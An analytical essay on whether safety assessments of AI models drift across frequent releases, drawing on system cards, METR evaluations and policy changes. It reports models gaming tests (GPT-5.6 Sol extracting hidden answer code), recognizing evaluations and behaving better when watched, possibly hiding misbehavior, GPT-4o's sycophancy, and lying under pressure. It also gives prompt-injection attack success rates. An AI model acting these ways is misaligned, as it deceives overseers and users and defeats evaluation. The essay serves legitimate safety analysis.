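In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so because models had behaved badly in a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not because of a gap between two neighboring releases. Anthropic then judged that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 didn't raise the risk beyond the August level. In the spring, it had similarly judged Opus 4.7 and 4.8 against its assessment of Mythos Preview. The conclusions are similar, but the later ones refer to a higher level of risk. To judge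 whether this is drift, an outsider would need to know what level would have stopped a release.

### Outside evaluators also argue from small steps

In November 2025 METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, and called it a "low-risk incremental improvement". METR had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create danger by automating AI research or by letting a model survive on its own outside human control.

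METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes for the new model, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The uncertainty was large, from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, but the result fitted the long-term trend.

This argument avoids the tolerance premise, because METR added up the progress it expected instead of assuming that small steps never matter. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it calculated that OpenAI's models might reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, still below the level it thought dangerous. The conclusion covered only six months and assumed no sudden breakthrough, though METR said it couldn't rule one out. It also depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR hadn't verified, for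 example that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

By June 2026, time-horizon measurements had become unreliable. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

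| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 2.7 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | Not reported | 71 hours |
| Count as success | 3.8 hours | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. METR therefore relied most on the comparison with earlier models when it had the weakest direct evidence. Its conclusion was a reasonable best guess, but we can't tell from a trend whether a particular model has departed from it.

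Such reports also cover only some releases. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation reports, and it shows none in the seven months between those on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. The six-month forecast had run out before the second report appeared. Only two of the 19 Claude models, 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 5.5, have a report on the list, although METR also tested Mythos 5.1 and has reviewed developers' own risk assessments.

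### Why drift is a real concern

Frequent releases make each step look small, but the total change is large. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the best model in October 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects in a test of real remote work, and eight months later Fable 5 completed 16.1%. An assessment made in October would have been a poor guide to what people could do with these models by June.

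Many tests can no longer measure such changes. By February 2026, Claude models had near-perfect scores on Anthropic's standard tests of harmful requests. Anthropic wrote harder tests, but Opus 4.6 still responded harmlessly more than 99% of the time. Opus 4.6 had also saturated most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to rule out dangerous research ability.

Anthropic therefore relied partly on asking its own researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague. None of 7 thought so for Sonnet 4.5, none of 18 for Opus 4.5 and none of 16 for Opus 4.6. These answers are useful evidence about whether the models had reached that threshold, but they couldn't show how quickly the models were approaching it. A later test does this better because it has a fixed target, which lets anyone measure the remaining distance. Opus 5.5 solved 55.8% of a set of real engineering problems, and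 Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would solve 85%.

Another difficulty is that models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. In one evaluation, Opus 4.7 said it was being tested in about 9% of conversations, compared with about 1% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10% of cases and never recognizes a test. Its successor misbehaves in 15% of real cases, but recognizes half of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. The successor misbehaves in only 7.5% of tests, so it looks safer than the old model even though it is less safe.

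Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't solve this. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model may be worse at detecting tests, or it may detect them without mentioning them.

Context drift adds to the risk even if a model's behavior stays the same. Early chatbots mostly answered questions, whereas newer models write and run code, use websites and direct other models. Anthropic reported that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily as an agent, for coding and other work. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 actions, someone who asks it 20 questions a day would wait almost 14 years, on average, for the first harmful answer. An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would take its first harmful action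 after 20 days, on average.

### Why the releases may not drift far

Developers often test again instead of relying on old results. An August 2026 update to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, for example, includes new assessments of biological and chemical risks, hacking and AI self-improvement for a model in an existing series. The Claude cards also repeat many tests with each release. These results are much more than a list of differences from the previous version, though they are not always a full assessment.

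A developer can also choose to hold a model back. Anthropic found such a "striking leap" between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview that it gave the new model only to selected partners, although its formal policy didn't require this. The partners could use it only for defensive cybersecurity while Anthropic worked on safeguards that would let it release similar models more widely.

Governments can interrupt a series of releases too. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 was released, the US government banned foreign citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it suspended access for everyone until it had built a better system for blocking attempts to bypass the safeguards. The government acted on a fault found in use and didn't need to compare Fable 5 with an earlier Claude model.

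On some measures, the models have become much safer. One is resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to make an AI agent work against its user. On one outside benchmark, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. It was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.0% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat easier to attack than Opus 4.7 in several settings, but later versions recovered the loss.

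Some of these improvements may look larger than they are. In another test using coding tasks, an automated attacker succeeded in 58% of attempts against Haiku 4.5 but less than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5. The testers had trained the attacker against earlier Claude models, so it was good at finding those models' weaknesses. An attacker trained against Haiku 5.5 might succeed more often.

The models also don't improve on everything at once. Sonnet 5.5 was less likely than Sonnet 5 to cheat by using available answers without telling the user, but more likely, under pressure, to state something it believed to be false. These mixed results are evidence against steady drift in one direction, though a reviewer still has to check each hazard separately.

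### A routine update that went wrong at once

Some people worry more about sudden jumps than about gradual drift. OpenAI described an example in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

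In the usual checks, automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early explanation was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users may also rate flattering answers highly, so a signal based on their ratings can increase sycophancy.

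A jump like this defeats the tolerance premise, so the similarity argument fails at a single step, without any accumulated drift. People usually judge the size of a change by what the developer altered, but a small alteration to training can have a large effect on behavior. The earlier calculation that n steps can add up to at most n × d doesn't apply here, because it assumes that no single step exceeds d.

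Anchored comparisons offer little extra protection here. If version 1 had a full assessment and version 2 contains the jump, version 1 is both the predecessor and the anchor. Comparing the two on tests that don't measure sycophancy will miss the problem. Reviewers need to test for more kinds of behavior, release updates gradually and be able to withdraw them quickly.

However, jumps are easier to notice once people use the system. Users saw that the new GPT-4o behaved differently from the version they had used a few days earlier. If the same increase in flattery had come in ten small updates, each might have seemed unremarkable, and OpenAI would have found it harder to decide which one to withdraw. OpenAI could also go back to a recent version that users liked, whereas after ten updates the last good version might have lacked many features that users relied on.

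The GPT-4o case also involved context drift. OpenAI admitted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medicine than to someone choosing an essay title, so this gradual shift in use made the model's sudden change more dangerous.

The Claude series contains both gradual changes and jumps. The score on the remote-work test roughly doubled between Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Fable 5 in June. Better-documented failures tend to be jumps, perhaps partly because jumps are easier to document, so the GPT-4o case does not show that gradual drift is rare.

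### Has deviance become normal at AI companies?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's term to the growing trust in AI agents. Language models are unpredictable and attackers can manipulate them with prompt injection, yet companies let agents act on the models' outputs with little supervision. Rehberger thinks organizations mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. In January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison predicted that coding agents would have their own Challenger disaster.

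The comparison fits some users well. Someone who checks every command before an agent runs it, then stops because nothing has gone wrong, has relaxed a standard without learning much about the hazard. Evidence from developers is more mixed. A measured fall in successful attacks, such as the one for the Haiku models, is a good reason to allow an agent to do more, but it doesn't justify treating the agent as secure, since some attacks still succeed.

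Vaughan's term also requires a group to depart from its *own* standard, so changes to written policies are more relevant than risky products in general. Anthropic, for example, lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the new rule was weaker and that a firm promise to test at least every six months would have been better. The company had learned something about its testing, but not that the models were less dangerous, so the longer interval was justified only if the tests became more thorough.

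Anthropic changed the policy again in version 3.0, dropping its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. According to GovAI, the company argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. It kept its existing safeguards and introduced regular Risk Reports. Unlike the quiet process at NASA, this was a public decision about competition, but it didn't result from a better understanding of the hazard either.

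The hardest case is the spring 2026 revision of the higher weapons threshold. The old version covered models able to "significantly help" threat actors make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new version covers models that can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop such weapons. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls it a weakening because a model could give significant help without replacing an expert.

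Anthropic's defense is that its past arguments for why models didn't reach the old threshold would also show that they didn't reach the new one. We would expect this if the new threshold were higher, because any model below the old threshold would also be below the new one. To rule out drift in the standard, Anthropic would need to show that models below the new threshold are also below the old one. It could do this by judging each new model against both versions for a while.

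METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported misbehavior in GPT-5.6 Sol, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse problems too. METR also explained what would change its mind, so this is not an argument one could make after any bad result. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

This position is consistent, but it makes improvement hard to recognize, because a fall in detected misbehavior could mean that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding misbehavior. METR says outsiders can't tell which from ordinary tests before release and would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

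The same limit applies when public documents are used as evidence of normalization. Vaughan could study internal NASA records and trace how engineers' warnings weakened on the way to senior managers. A system card gives the final conclusion, but usually not who disagreed, which results first worried the reviewers or how close they came to refusing approval. Legal agreements can also limit outside reports. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

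The documents can show that a company changed its standard and what reason it gave. In these cases, several standards became looser, and the reasons given were often about testing, competition or wording rather than new evidence of safety. In August 2026, however, Anthropic responded to incidents by raising its estimate of the risk. That is some evidence against normalization, because NASA's managers had tended to treat new damage as confirmation that the shuttle could tolerate it.

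### Users who still trust the old version

Drift can also affect the people who use a system. Over time, a doctor learns when a diagnostic program is reliable and which of its warnings to take seriously. If the developer then updates the program, the doctor may keep trusting it in the same way, even though that trust comes from using an earlier version.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases where a system answers the same question differently after an update and users can't tell why. Sometimes the developer never recorded the relevant change. In other cases, the explanation is buried in technical documents, or a doctor treating an emergency has no time to read it. Ferrario and Hatherley stress that an update can comply fully with the law and still change how much people should rely on the system.

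If developers told users about every update, users would soon ignore the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that developers track several aspects of a system's trustworthiness and notify people when a change is large enough to matter for their work. A doctor and an auditor might therefore receive different notices. The threshold is difficult to choose. OpenAI, for example, didn't announce the GPT-4o update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle.

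A notification rule also needs the right baseline. Suppose a hospital tells its doctors about an update only if it changes the program's advice from the previous version for more than 5% of patients. Ten updates that each change the advice for a different 4% could affect 40% of patients without any notice. If the hospital instead compared each update with the last version it had explained to its doctors, it would notify them at the second update, when the total reached 8%.
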